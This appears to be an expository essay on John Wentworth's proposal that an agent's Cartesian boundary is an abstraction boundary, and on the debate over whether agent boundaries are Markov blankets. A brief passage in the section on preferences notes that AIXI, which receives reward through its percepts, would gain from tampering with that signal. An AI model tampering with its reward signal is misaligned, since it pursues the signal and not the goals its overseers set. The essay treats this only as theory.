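# The Cartesian Boundary as an Abstraction Boundary: John Wentworth's Proposal and the Dispute over Markov Blankets

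## Agents, environments and abstraction: the ideas behind the proposal

Theories of rational choice usually divide the world into an agent, which takes in observations and chooses actions, and an environment, which receives the actions and returns further observations. The line between them is called the Cartesian boundary, after René Descartes, who separated mind from matter. A description of the world that lists every atom has no such line around physical agents such as people, animals and robots. In June 2020 John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), proposed that the boundary exists only in a high-level model of the world. He argued that it appears there for much the same reason that an astronomer can treat a distant star as a point. His proposal combines older ideas about agents, probability and abstraction.

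### The Cartesian boundary

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, defined the boundary as one that lets only sensory information in and only motor outputs out. In a strictly Cartesian universe, no event could therefore kill the agent or alter its processing. Eating a psychedelic mushroom breaks this rule. The mushroom may show the eater strange things, but it also changes the computation with which the eater thinks, and that change does not arrive as an observation. An agent that drops an anvil on its own head also breaks the rule.

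A video game comes close to the ideal of an agent separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a player, Alexei, who sees the game only through a screen and affects it only through a controller. To Alexei, the game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

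AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner, is the formal counterpart of Alexei. It gives some probability to every computable environment, with more for those that a short program can generate, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not in the class of things it reasons about. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) call it a Cartesian dualist because its actions respond to what it perceives, but nothing in the environment can overwrite the policy that selects them.

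### Agents inside the world they model

Demski and Garrabrant contrast Alexei with Emmy, an embedded agent, meaning one that is a physical part of the world it models and acts on. Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

That last property is why the Cartesian boundary disappears at the level of atoms. The atoms in Emmy's hand obey the same laws as the atoms in the cup she is holding. Forces act across every point of her skin, and she exchanges matter with the room at each breath. A list of particles and their motions doesn't label some motions "observations" and others "actions". A large enough environment may also contain a second copy of Emmy running the same reasoning. It is then unclear whether her decision controls one body or two, because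 the answer depends on where she draws the line around herself.

This is also a problem for the mathematics. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an AIXI agent whose environment contains another AIXI agent. That environment is outside the class that AIXI considers, so any theorem that assumes the true environment is in the class does not apply.

Wyeth and Hutter tried removing the boundary between agent and environment from the formalism. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses a single universal distribution to predict the whole history, including actions, as though one process had produced all of it. They proved that for some sequences of actions its predictions fail to converge to the correct ones, even in an environment that only echoes each action back. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce such a sequence, so whether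 the agent would behave well in practice remains open. A standard renormalisation of the distribution does let it learn deterministic environments. Still, the result suggests that the theory relied on the boundary and that something else would have to take its place. Wentworth's approach was instead to explain where the boundary comes from.

### Conditional independence and Markov blankets

The explanation relies on conditional independence. Two quantities are conditionally independent given a third if someone who already knows the third learns nothing about one of them from the other.

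Take a chain of three variables: rain overnight, the state of the pavement in the morning, and whether a passer-by slips. Rain affects slipping only through the pavement. Suppose the pavement is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.1 otherwise, and that people slip with probability 0.2 on wet pavement and 0.02 on dry. Someone who has not seen the pavement should then care a good deal about the rain, which raises the chance of a slip from 3.8% to 18.2%. Someone who can see that the pavement is wet puts the chance at 20% whether or not it rained. Perhaps a street cleaner came by, but it makes no difference. In symbols, with the bar meaning "given":

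P(slip | wet, rain) = P(slip | wet)

Judea Pearl coined the term "Markov blanket" in 1988 for a set of variables which, once known, make what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. For example, if rain wets the pavement and someone slips on it, the pavement is a Markov blanket with the rain inside and the slip outside. Blankets are not unique, since any larger set that contains a blanket is also one. There is a separate dispute over whether the edge of an agent is a blanket, and whether it must always consist of the same variables.

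### The claim that embedded agency reduces to abstraction

Wentworth's interest in abstraction began with *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), which argued that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". He reasons that an agent's map of the world is inside the world and smaller than it, so the map has to leave most of the information out. A paper street map of New York, for example, has no room for the position of every atom in the streets. Wentworth allows an exception for worlds with enough symmetry to permit perfect compression, but he doubts that this describes many real systems. A map is useless if nobody can predict anything from it, so an embedded agent needs a way to discard information and still predict some things reliably. This is what Wentworth means by abstraction.

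*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalises the size constraint by modelling an agent as a process that the environment simulates. The process has inputs, outputs and a finite set of internal states. The size of that set limits the agent's capacity, and therefore the behaviours it can produce.

Wentworth then went through the other problems on Demski and Garrabrant's list. To choose between actions, an agent must be able to work out from its map what would happen if it acted differently, so the map must represent cause and effect, and the agent must be able to locate itself on the map. Wentworth required only a representation of the pieces that the agent's computation or actions will change, not a hard boundary. An agent that improves itself must carry its goals over from an old map to a better one. An agent with parts that pursue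 their own goals must recognise other map-makers in the world. Wentworth warned that drawing a box around the whole agent and ignoring its contents would not work for this purpose.

In *The Plan − 2023 Version*, Wentworth defended the same view with the example of a bacterium. He imagined a function that searches a low-level physics simulation for anything that reliably copies itself. No two bacteria match atom for atom, so the function needs a definition of "copy" that settles which details to ignore. He estimated that finding this definition is perhaps 80% of the difficulty.

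The weak point of the claim is self-reference. If a map is part of the world, events in the world can depend on what the map shows. Wentworth's example is a prankster in the transport department who watches Google's traffic map and closes roads to make it wrong. He expected that a theory of ordinary maps would eventually supply the rules for maps of this kind. Abram Demski, replying under *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, thought this might work but warned that setting self-reference aside allows many tempting simplifications, some of which may turn out to be the wrong kind of object altogether. Demski was also unsure that an embedded agent's beliefs should be probabilities in the usual sense. Wentworth was more confident that they would end up looking like probabilities. Neither had a proof, and Wentworth presented the essay as an account of his intuition. The 2020 proposal does not depend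 on the whole reduction succeeding, only on a workable definition of abstraction.

### The abstraction condition

Wentworth developed that definition in a series of posts, *Abstraction 2020*, in which he sought a theory of abstraction suitable for embedded agency. The most polished statement of the definition is *Public Static*, which he published two days before the proposal about agents.

*Public Static* starts from a low-level model, such as the position and velocity of every molecule in a gas, and a list of questions to answer, such as the pressure on the container. A high-level model keeps the information relevant to those questions and drops the rest. For a gas near equilibrium, the temperature, volume and number of particles are enough. Wentworth noticed that this definition is too easy to satisfy, because anything counts as a high-level model of anything else if the modeller can choose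 the questions afterwards to fit what the model contains.

His remedy was to fix the questions in advance: they are the questions about things far away. Call the part of interest X, anything far from it Y, and the variables between them Z. The variables in Z are the noisy intermediates, which carry influence between X and Y and destroy most of the detail on the way. When someone types "4+3" into a Python prompt, the exact voltages in the processor have no bearing on anything more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they encode. The part of X that still matters at a distance is its summary, f(X), and the condition on it is

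P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

Someone who knows the summary can predict Y exactly as well as someone who knows every detail of X. The equation averages over the intermediates, Z, so this assumes that neither person observes them. "Noisy" here covers anything that keeps the detail from getting through, even if it isn't random. For example, a brick wall counts because it blocks the view of a garden.

Now take two parts, X1 and X2, far from each other, with summaries f1 and f2. Any joint distribution satisfies P(X1, X2) = P(X1) P(X2 | X1), and the abstraction condition allows f1 to replace X1 in the last term. Applied in the other direction, the condition makes f2 sufficient for everything in X2 that bears on X1, so P(X2 | f1) splits into P(X2 | f2) P(f2 | f1). Writing P(X1) as P(X1 | f1) P(f1) and collecting the terms gives

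P(X1, X2) = P(X1 | f1) P(X2 | f2) P(f1, f2)

Suppose X1 and X2 are the full arrangements of plasma in two distant stars. Their summaries, f1 and f2, each contain seven numbers, which give the star's total mass, its momentum and the position of its centre of mass. P(X1 | f1) is the probability distribution over the first star's possible internal arrangements given its summary, and P(X2 | f2) is the same for the second. P(f1, f2) contains all the dependence between the stars. If they orbit a common centre, for instance, we can learn a good deal about one star's momentum from the other's. But once all fourteen numbers are known, observing a flare on the first star doesn't help us predict flares on the second.

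Factorising the joint distribution can greatly reduce how many numbers are needed to specify it. If two parts each have 1,000 possible states and each summary has two possible values, a full table needs 999,999 independent numbers. The factorised version needs 998 for each part and 3 for the summaries, or 1,999 in all. *Public Static* proves the factorisation for any number of parts, provided that no two are close together.

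The equation holds only approximately for real stars. A lopsided star pulls on its neighbours slightly differently from a round one, although the difference fades with distance much faster than the pull itself. The right summary also depends on what Y includes. Seven numbers are enough to predict orbits, but if Y includes spectrograph readings, which reveal a star's surface temperature and composition, the summary needs more information.

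Agents also intervene in the world, so a condition on prediction is not enough. *Public Static* adds a causal version, in which the distant effects of setting X to some state depend only on the summary of that state. The strictest form of this condition fails for ordinary physical abstractions. For example, the laws of fluid flow break down if someone pushes all the molecules in a small region into one corner, even though the number of molecules in the region stays the same. Wentworth's weaker version considers only interventions that leave the details in a state drawn at random from those compatible with the summary.

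### Exact abstraction

Abstractions in programming and mathematics have no intermediate variables. The rest of a program, including nearby code, depends on a function's inputs and outputs but not on its internal variables. A programmer can use a data structure through its interface without knowing how it stores anything. In algebra, a theorem that follows from the group axioms holds for both the integers under addition and the rotations of a cube. *Public Static* treats these cases as exact abstraction, where Z is empty and the summary contains everything relevant to any variable outside X, near or far.

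Hardware only approximates this. A logic gate on a chip reads both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and noise in the wires occasionally produces the wrong answer. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* therefore treats the exact abstractions of mathematics and computer science as an unusual corner case with "zero fuzz".

In AIXI, the environment depends on the agent only through the agent's actions, the agent depends on the environment only through its percepts, and no noisy variables lie between the two. For a person or a laptop, many things do lie between agent and environment, such as air and cables, and Wentworth's model of an agent starts by including these intermediate variables.

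## Wentworth's model of an agent

Wentworth posted the proposal on the forum LessWrong on 11 June 2020. He started with a program on a laptop so that confusing intuitions about agency would stay out of the argument until the structure was in place.

### A program on a laptop

The program is a two-line Python script that sets x to 12 and prints 5x + 3, so 63 appears on the screen. The source code specifies this behaviour but not the machine code, the register that holds the 12, or the voltage in any transistor. Many different arrangements of atoms would count as running the script correctly.

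Wentworth uses the term "compiler stack" for everything that turns source code into one of those arrangements, including the physical hardware as well as the compiler and the operating system. He describes what its designers must achieve by dividing the world into the laptop, the things far away from it (such as the user), and the noisy intermediates, such as air molecules and communication lines. The user can't detect the voltage in one transistor, and the laptop can't detect the position of one molecule in the user's coffee. Only a summary of each side reaches the other. Wentworth calls the summary of the laptop the laptop's "output" and the summary of the rest of the world the laptop's "input". Someone across the room with a good enough sensor counts as close to the chip, so "far away" doesn't necessarily refer to physical distance.

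The designers then have to make the output match the source code on any input and ensure that nothing else about the laptop affects the outside world. A program can meet the first requirement but not the second. For example, a login program might compare a password letter by letter and stop at the first mismatch. It always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when the first few letters are correct, so an attacker with a precise clock can work out the password one letter at a time. Wentworth calls externally visible behaviour like this a leak in the abstraction.

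Row hammer is a leak inside the machine in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that the electrical disturbance can flip bits in the next row, which may belong to another program. A reader raised this case in a comment on Wentworth's March 2020 post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, and was unsure how it fit his theory. The laptop model provides a name for row hammer but no way to predict which details of a chip will matter.

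The proposal drew little direct discussion. LessWrong's *Abstraction*, the forum's index of posts on the topic, lists three comments, and none of the commenters disputed the model itself. One suggested that programming languages differ in how Cartesian they are. Some programmers want a rigid language in which the same code always behaves the same way, so that they can reason about a program as if it existed outside the machine that runs it. The commenter preferred languages that let a program change its own source while running, which makes the program more embedded. A second commenter wanted both fixed behaviour and the ability to write programs that write programs. Another replied that checking code in advance is useful to anyone who has to deliver software to many different users and machines.

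### From program to agent

To get from the laptop to an agent, Wentworth imagines that the source code specifies an AI that behaves like one. He calls this step trivial, because the rest of the construction stays the same. Let A be all the low-level variables of the agent, E those of the far-away environment, and f_A and f_E their summaries. The abstraction condition becomes

P(E | A) = P(E | f_A) and P(A | E) = P(A | f_E)

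and the joint distribution factorises as before:

P(A, E) = P(A | f_A) P(E | f_E) P(f_A, f_E)

Wentworth calls the agent summary, f_A, the agent's "actions" and the environment summary, f_E, the agent's "observations". All the dependence between the two sides is in the last factor, P(f_A, f_E). If the script asked the user for x, for example, f_E would be the number the user has in mind and f_A the number on the screen. This factor would put nearly all its weight on pairs such as 12 and 63, or 13 and 68.

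If the condition is only about prediction, it can confuse input with output. Once the script has printed 63, the user remembers seeing it, and that memory is information about the outside world that bears on the state of the laptop. The memory would then count as part of the laptop's "input", although it never went into the laptop. The causal version avoids this because changing the user's memory would not affect the laptop, while changing the number on the screen would change the memory. Wentworth describes the model in words and does not specify which version he intends, but his use of "input" and "output" seems to need the causal one.

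### How noise produces the boundary

A small example shows how the summaries arise. Suppose an agent holds two bits, an output bit and a detail bit, which are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. A chain of relays carries both bits to the environment. Each relay copies the output bit perfectly and flips the detail bit with probability 0.1. After n relays, the detail bit is wrong with probability

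p = (1 − 0.8ⁿ) / 2

and the information that survives about it, in bits, is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

| Relays | Chance that the detail bit arrives wrong | Information surviving about it (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 33.6% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 44.6% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 49.4% | 0.0001 |

The output bit still arrives intact after 20 relays. Someone who knows the agent's detail bit would be right 50.6% of the time when predicting the copy of it that arrives, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The output bit alone is therefore a nearly sufficient summary of the agent, and P(E | A) almost equals P(E | f_A).

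"Nearly" depends on how much detail there is. An agent with 10,000 detail bits would leak about one bit in total through the same 20 relays, as much as the output bit carries. Ten more relays would reduce the leak to about a hundredth of a bit. A physical object has vastly more than 10,000 details, but the number of relays needed grows only logarithmically with the number of details.

The result also assumes that nobody observes the noise. Anyone who kept a log of the flips could count them and recover the detail bit exactly. Wentworth defends the assumption in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* with the example of someone who wants to know whether one voltage in a processor matters to the answer on the screen, and who is happy to average over the likely voltages of the neighbouring wires.

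The example assumes that the output bit survives. In a laptop, engineers ensure this by building gates that clean up the signal at each step. The abstraction condition describes the result but doesn't explain why some information gets through when most does not.

### Leaks

Suppose the agent also has a side channel, a lamp on its case that lights up whenever the detail bit is 1. An observer who knows only the output bit gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on, while one who also knows the detail bit knows whether it is on. The output bit is no longer a sufficient summary, however many relays there are. We could cover the lamp, or we could add the detail bit to the summary, which makes the equation true again but the agent more complicated.

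Even a faint side channel can reveal the detail bit. Suppose a sensor reads the bit correctly only 60% of the time, which gives about 0.03 bits of information per reading. If the bit stays the same and the errors are independent, the majority of 101 readings will be right about 98% of the time. An observer's distance, in Wentworth's sense, therefore depends partly on how long the observer can keep looking.

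For a laptop, the source code shows whether the lamp is an output or a leak, but a person has no source code to consult. Suppose a poker player blushes whenever she has a good hand. The blush is information about her that matters to the other players, so by definition it belongs in the agent summary and counts as one of her actions. But she didn't choose to blush and would prefer to hide it, which makes it look like a leak.

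The psychedelic mushroom that Yudkowsky used to show how the Cartesian boundary fails raises the same problem on the input side. The abstraction condition permits two descriptions of eating it. If the environment summary includes the mushroom's chemistry, eating it is an observation, although a strange one that changes how the eater thinks. If the summary omits the chemistry, the boundary leaks, because the chemistry affects the eater without appearing in the summary.

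### Uncertainty about inputs

Wentworth uses "input" to mean the environment summary, which he says might more properly be called an output of the environment. In the traditional picture, an agent's input is instead whatever data reaches it. That data has passed through the noisy intermediates and may convey the summary imperfectly, so Wentworth concludes that agents may not know their own inputs perfectly.

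The change in vocabulary matters when an error changes a value in transit. Suppose the user means to enter 12, but a sticky key turns it into 122 and the script prints 613. A programmer would normally say the script worked correctly on a bad input. If the keyboard is one of the noisy intermediates, Wentworth's definition implies the input was 12 and the output was wrong.

With an exact abstraction, such as AIXI's boundary, the environment summary and the incoming data are the same thing. Wentworth considered two ways to keep the traditional definition of "input" for physical agents. One was to use the word for the incoming data, but the high-level model contains no such object, and the factorisation would be less clean. The other was to count the intermediates as part of the environment. He rejected this because it restores a hard boundary around the agent, which real agents don't have.

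Wentworth compared the idea with Abram Demski's writing on radical probabilism. In a talk on 21 June 2020, Demski associated this view chiefly with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a reasoner becomes certain of a proposition and conditions on it. Radical probabilists also allow evidence that makes a proposition more probable without making it certain.

For example, a woman glimpses a harbour signal through fog and comes away 90% confident that it is red. She thinks a ferry stops with probability 0.95 at a red signal and 0.05 at a green one. Jeffrey's rule weights the two cases by her new confidence:

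P(stops) = 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

She never has to describe the exact light that reached her eye. Many Bayesians dislike the unexplained jump to 90%, and Demski thinks they will prefer an equivalent method from Judea Pearl, called virtual evidence. Pearl's method uses only a likelihood ratio for the glimpse, which was nine times as likely if the signal was red as if it was green. This takes her to 90% if she started at even odds, or to 69% if she had given red only a 20% chance.

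A defender of the traditional view can reply that even if a camera is unreliable, the image file contains definite pixels, and a reasoner can condition on those and infer the rest. This works, and it shows that Wentworth's claim is weaker than radical probabilism. An agent with a perfect record of its incoming data would still be uncertain about its inputs in his sense, because the data is noisy. Engineers have long modelled robots that infer a hidden state from unreliable sensors. Wentworth adds the claim that the incoming data has no well-defined place in the high-level model, because there is no single point at which it arrives.

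### Where the edge lies

This claim came out of an exchange in August 2019 or later, in the comments on his essay on embedded agency. Wentworth had described picturing the universe as a giant circuit and an agent as a box around a finite piece of it. A commenter replied that this did not resemble being a person, and asked whether the agent included a knee reflex, a sudden reaction to pain, or picking at scabs, which no part of the commenter endorsed. The commenter had arranged a bedroom to encourage reading and fresh air, and felt that the room was more "me optimising" than the part of the nervous system that jumps at loud noises.

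Wentworth answered that he expected some freedom in where to draw the box. On the input side, a chain of causes carries data to the brain, and "me" could begin at the eye, the photoreceptor or the optic nerve. His criterion for the output side was clearer, namely whatever a person assumes they control when making plans. This is still flexible, since he could count his car as part of himself while driving it.

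The 2020 model explains why the choice of edge often makes little difference. Suppose the relay example is reversed, so that the environment sends the two bits and the agent receives them. If one modeller puts the agent's edge after the 18th relay and another after the 20th, their records of the detail bit disagree 18% of the time, but their records of the other bit, which is the environment summary, always agree. Similarly, the eye, the photoreceptors and the optic nerve carry mostly similar information about distant things. The argument fails if something important happens between the candidate edges. In someone with a severed optic nerve, the photoreceptors still respond to a distant lighthouse, but their signals don't reach the brain.

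According to Wentworth, outputs appear sharp because the high-level model contains the agent's output but not its incoming data, so only the output has a sharp definition. This suggests that the difference between inputs and outputs is largely one of vocabulary. The model treats A and E alike, and a motor command also passes through nerves, muscles and fingers on its way out. Outgoing data is as hard to pin down as incoming data, and the environment summary is as well defined as the agent summary.

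Other theories also allow the boundary to move. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) holds that an agent's boundary need not coincide with its skin, and that people may lose some agency and autonomy when intelligent technologies change it. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* starts with a table of the agent's possible choices, the possible environments, and the result of each combination. For example, the agent might carry an umbrella or leave it at home, in rain or sun, and end up wet or dry. The framework then derives inputs and outputs from this table, partly so that they depend less on exactly where the boundary is. But the table already assumes an agent with choices, whereas Wentworth starts from low-level variables and has to explain what makes some of them an agent.

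### What makes the system an agent

The abstraction condition can't explain this by itself, because it gives a boundary around a system whether or not there is an agent inside. It holds for the script that prints 63 and for a pair of distant stars. If every summary were an action, a star's mass, momentum and position would be its actions.

To account for agency, Wentworth adds that the agent pictures itself through the same division into agent and environment. It prefers some environment summaries to others and optimises its own summary to bring about the ones it prefers. The script does neither. The claim also helps distinguish the poker player's bets, which she optimises, from her blush, which she does not. But the blush still affects the other players, which implies that the agent summary is different from the agent's choices. Wentworth calls both "outputs".

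One advantage of defining preferences over the environment summary is that an agent that wants a warm house gains nothing by holding a match under its own thermometer. The match changes the incoming data, not the temperature of the house. But AIXI receives its reward as part of its percepts, so tampering with the signal would serve it just as well if it found a way. The difficulty about direction also applies to preferences. For example, a woman might pay for trees that will grow after her death. The trees will never affect her, so on the causal reading they are not in the environment summary and she can't have preferences about them. On the predictive reading they are in it, because their existence is evidence that she paid.

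Wentworth did not define optimisation in the 2020 proposal, and he and Demski had disagreed in the earlier comments about where to look for a definition. Wentworth wanted to begin with an agent that takes in information, computes for a while and makes one decision. He argued that it should be possible to describe an agent without describing the process that produced it, since people recognised that cats pursue goals long before they knew about evolution. Demski preferred to picture an agent as something like a flow through a fluid. He doubted that anything with the internal structure of an agent could exist without a learning process somewhere in its past, and he pointed out that cats don't get everything right on the first try. He still encouraged Wentworth to continue with the static version if it was producing results. The 2020 model is static in this sense, with one agent, one environment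 and a summary of each, and it leaves out how the agent learns or came to exist.

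## Whether the boundary is a Markov blanket

Wentworth's 2020 post does not use the term "Markov blanket", but he has discussed the idea elsewhere. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, recalls in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* seeing Wentworth present it at several meetings. The idea's link to the 2020 proposal follows from the abstraction condition.

### Blankets in Wentworth's model

The noisy intermediates can form what Wentworth later called a structural Markov blanket, a fixed set of nodes that cuts a graph of the world in two. In the relay example, all influence passes along a single chain, so once someone has read both bits at the tenth relay, looking inside the agent doesn't help them predict what reaches the environment. The tenth relay is therefore a blanket between agent and environment.

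This can fail if both sides act on the same intermediate, because knowing the intermediate can then create a dependence between them. Suppose a laptop and its user can both make noise, and a microphone between them records only the total volume. Even if the two noises are unrelated, someone who knows that the total was high and the user was silent can infer that the laptop was loud.

Wentworth avoids the problem because he averages over the intermediates. His blanket is the agent summary, f_A. Anyone who knows the whole agent, A, also knows f_A, so the condition P(E | A) = P(E | f_A) gives

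P(A, E | f_A) = P(A | f_A) P(E | A) = P(A | f_A) P(E | f_A)

Agent and environment are therefore independent given either the agent summary or, by the same argument, the environment summary. A summary doesn't have to be a set of nodes. A star's total mass, for example, is a sum over all its particles, and no node in a particle-by-particle graph contains it.

Blankets of this general kind are easy to find, since the agent's complete state is also one. The summary is useful because it is small: one bit out of two in the relay example, or seven numbers for a star.

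### The grasshopper

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, which Demski published in November 2023, presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that no Markov blanket can follow an agent as it moves. The argument uses a graph whose nodes are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times. A blanket is a set of these nodes. Whether a set is a blanket depends on the whole probability distribution, so the set has to be the same in every possible history. But an agent's movements depend on what happens around it, so it occupies different nodes in different histories, and no fixed set can contain all of the agent and nothing else in every history.

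*Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, an imagined conversation that Demski commented on in draft, illustrates the argument with a grasshopper that may hop in one of two directions. For example, the grasshopper might sit in the middle of three cells and hop away from a shadow that is equally likely to fall on its left or right.

| Cells inside the blanket | If it hops left | If it hops right |
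|---|---|---|
| Middle before the hop | Misses the grasshopper afterwards | Misses the grasshopper afterwards |
| Middle before, left after | Contains exactly the grasshopper | Contains air and misses the grasshopper |
| Middle before, left and right after | Contains air on the right | Contains air on the left |

The problem gets worse with time. After ten hops of equal length along a line, the grasshopper could be in any of 11 places, so a set of cells certain to contain it would be ten-elevenths air. The problem doesn't arise for an object that sits still or moves at a predictable speed in a predictable direction.

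Waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. Demski points out that someone who knows the value of every variable can't learn anything about one part of the world from another, so every set of nodes would trivially count as a blanket.

A modeller could instead give the grasshopper its own node at each moment, wherever it is. A fixed set of nodes would then work, but the modeller would not need those nodes to find the grasshopper, because the model would already contain a node labelled "grasshopper". Demski adds that a graph with one node per neuron has the same defect, because nobody could draw the graph without first recognising the animal as a single object.

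This dilemma also applies to the 2020 proposal, because Wentworth takes the agent's variables as given. They can be a fixed list for a laptop on a desk but not for a grasshopper, and the abstraction condition doesn't explain how to pick out the grasshopper's variables.

### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied that Eisenstat's argument assumed too narrow a notion of a blanket. He expected that any random variable that makes one chunk of the world independent of another would count, whether or not it corresponds to a set of nodes. Demski gave the example of the temperature of the skin surface, wherever the skin is. In the three-cell world, this variable equals the temperature on the left if the grasshopper hopped left and the temperature on the right if it hopped right. It has a definite value in every history, although the rule for computing it from the physics may be complicated.

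Demski then added a note to his post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. He later marked the post as no longer endorsed.

Wentworth defended more of the argument than Demski did, even though he still thought that agent boundaries were basically Markov blankets. He reasoned that if we don't know in advance where the agent will be, we don't know which function of the variables is the blanket, and if we do know which function it is, we have presumably already assumed something about where the agent is. He concluded that the simplest version of the idea was missing a piece to do with the agent's location. Demski disagreed, arguing that a person can know that skin temperature, lighting and so on add up to a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

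Demski is right that the definition doesn't require this knowledge, but the location can still matter to the blanket. Suppose the grasshopper remembers which shadow it fled. Its memory is then correlated with its position, which can be worked out from the gap in the surrounding cells, so its memory is correlated with those cells even given its skin temperature. A blanket at a single moment would have to include the grasshopper's position as well as the state of its surface.

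### Recovering cause and effect

According to Demski, Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. A structural blanket comes from a causal graph, so the arrows crossing it show what affects what, while an arbitrary random variable has no such arrows. Demski guessed that the main loss would be this causal information, and he wanted an agent's boundary to have enough causal structure to distinguish inputs from outputs.

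Wentworth's own vocabulary depends on that distinction, which can't be drawn from probabilities alone. The link between 12 and 63 in his script would look the same if the user saw 63 on the screen first and then thought of 12. Only an intervention would show which one caused the other. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) raises a similar concern about the blankets used in neuroscience. It argues that a loose definition hides the difference between learning by observation and learning by intervention, and that an agent needs a representation of its own boundary to work out the consequences of its actions.

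A commenter under Demski's post proposed to restore causal direction through causal abstraction. This means building a high-level causal model and a map to it from the low-level one, so that each low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart. For example, if a modeller contracts the grasshopper's leg muscles in the low-level model and translates the outcome into high-level terms, the result must have the same probabilities as the intervention "hop left" in the high-level model. The arrows of the high-level model would then apply to variables such as skin temperature, even if those variables have complicated definitions.

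Causal abstraction seems like the right tool for the question of direction, and it resembles the causal version of the abstraction condition in *Public Static*. But to warm the grasshopper's skin, a modeller has to act on different cells in different histories, so the map must already include a rule for finding the grasshopper. Causal abstraction can therefore determine the direction only after something else has located the grasshopper.

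### Critch's and Garrabrant's definitions

Critch wanted to define the boundary of any living system, from a cell to a country. He divides the complete state of the world into an environment, an interior that he calls the viscera, and a boundary between them. The boundary has active features, which carry influence outwards, and passive features, which carry it inwards. He calls the result an "approximate directed Markov blanket".

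He measures the approximation with conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), which is the number of bits that X reveals about Y to someone who already knows Z. With V for the viscera, E for the environment, Act and Pas for the two kinds of boundary feature, and a prime for the next moment, the two leaks are

infiltration = I(V′, Act′ ; E | V, Act, Pas)

exfiltration = I(E′, Pas′ ; V | E, Act, Pas)

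For example, if radiation passes straight through the skin and alters a cell, the environment has affected the viscera without going through the passive boundary, which counts as infiltration. Critch averages each quantity over time or takes its maximum. The boundary is perfect when both quantities are zero.

The division into active and passive features also deals with the microphone problem. No feature of a perfect boundary responds directly to both sides at once, so the boundary's history completely separates the two sides if they start out unrelated and chance events on one side are independent of those on the other.

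Critch's features can be any functions of the world's state and needn't correspond to distinct regions of space, so they can follow a grasshopper as it moves. But his definition, like Wentworth's, tests a proposed division of the world and doesn't produce one. The result also depends on which histories the modeller considers likely. If nothing ever happened near the grasshopper, many arbitrary divisions would score as well as its skin does. The main difference from Wentworth is that Critch's variables describe every molecule in the world, whereas Wentworth's high-level model keeps only the summaries.

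In *Boundaries vs Frames*, written partly in response to Critch, Scott Garrabrant distinguished two ways of identifying an agent. One is to list its parts, such as the atoms inside it. The other is to factor the set of possible world states, so that each state combines one agent state with one environment state. Every list of parts gives a factorisation, but many factorisations don't correspond to any list.

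A world of three switches has eight possible states. If the agent is the first switch, it has two states and its environment has four. But the agent could also be whether the first two switches match, which again has two possible values. The environment's four states are then the combined positions of the first and third switches, and no switch or set of switches is the agent. Garrabrant thought this freedom was necessary for things like genes, memes and algorithms, which have no fixed physical parts. It also suits the grasshopper, whose internal state can be a factor of the world wherever the grasshopper lands.

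But this freedom makes the agent harder to find. There are 840 ways to factor the eight states into a two-valued agent and a four-valued environment, and only three of them have one switch as the agent and the other two as the environment. Garrabrant accepts this difficulty because he thinks that starting from a ready-made list of objects assumes about half the answer. For thick boundaries, he treats the boundary as the overlap between inside and outside, and requires the two to be independent once the boundary's state is known. Critch agreed with the distinction but wanted to keep the word "boundary" for both cases, since social boundaries rarely correspond to a division of particles, and Garrabrant did not object.

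### Friston's blankets and their critics

Markov blankets are well known outside statistics in large part because of the neuroscientist Karl Friston. His free energy principle describes self-organising systems, including living things, as minimising free energy, which is roughly how surprising their states are. Friston places a Markov blanket between such a system and its surroundings. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) explain that the blanket's sensory and active variables must mediate all interaction between inside and outside, and must also have a particular causal structure.

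Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that this treats a feature of a model as a feature of the world. They use "Pearl blanket" for the statistical tool and "Friston blanket" for a physical boundary that the tool is supposed to reveal. They criticise a 2013 simulation in which Friston found a blanket in a soup of interacting particles. He recorded which particles affected each other electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the interior, and worked out the blanket from those. The blanket particles formed a ring that looked like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues reply that a ring is unsurprising when particles mostly affect their neighbours. They also note that Friston gave no reason for leaving out the other forces in the simulation, and that he had to choose the interior before he could find the blanket.

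Their example of a knee reflex shows what can go wrong. A patient's spinal neurons fire if a doctor's hammer strikes the knee or if the patient's brain sends a command. In a causal graph, the standard blanket of a node consists of its causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. The blanket of the brain's command therefore includes the doctor's hammer. Including it makes statistical sense. Suppose a hammer strike and a command each occur half the time, independently. Once we know that the neurons fired, the probability of a command is two-thirds, but it drops to one-half if we also learn that the hammer struck. Still, nobody would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary. The blanket also changes if the modeller adds a node for the tendon between the hammer and the neurons.

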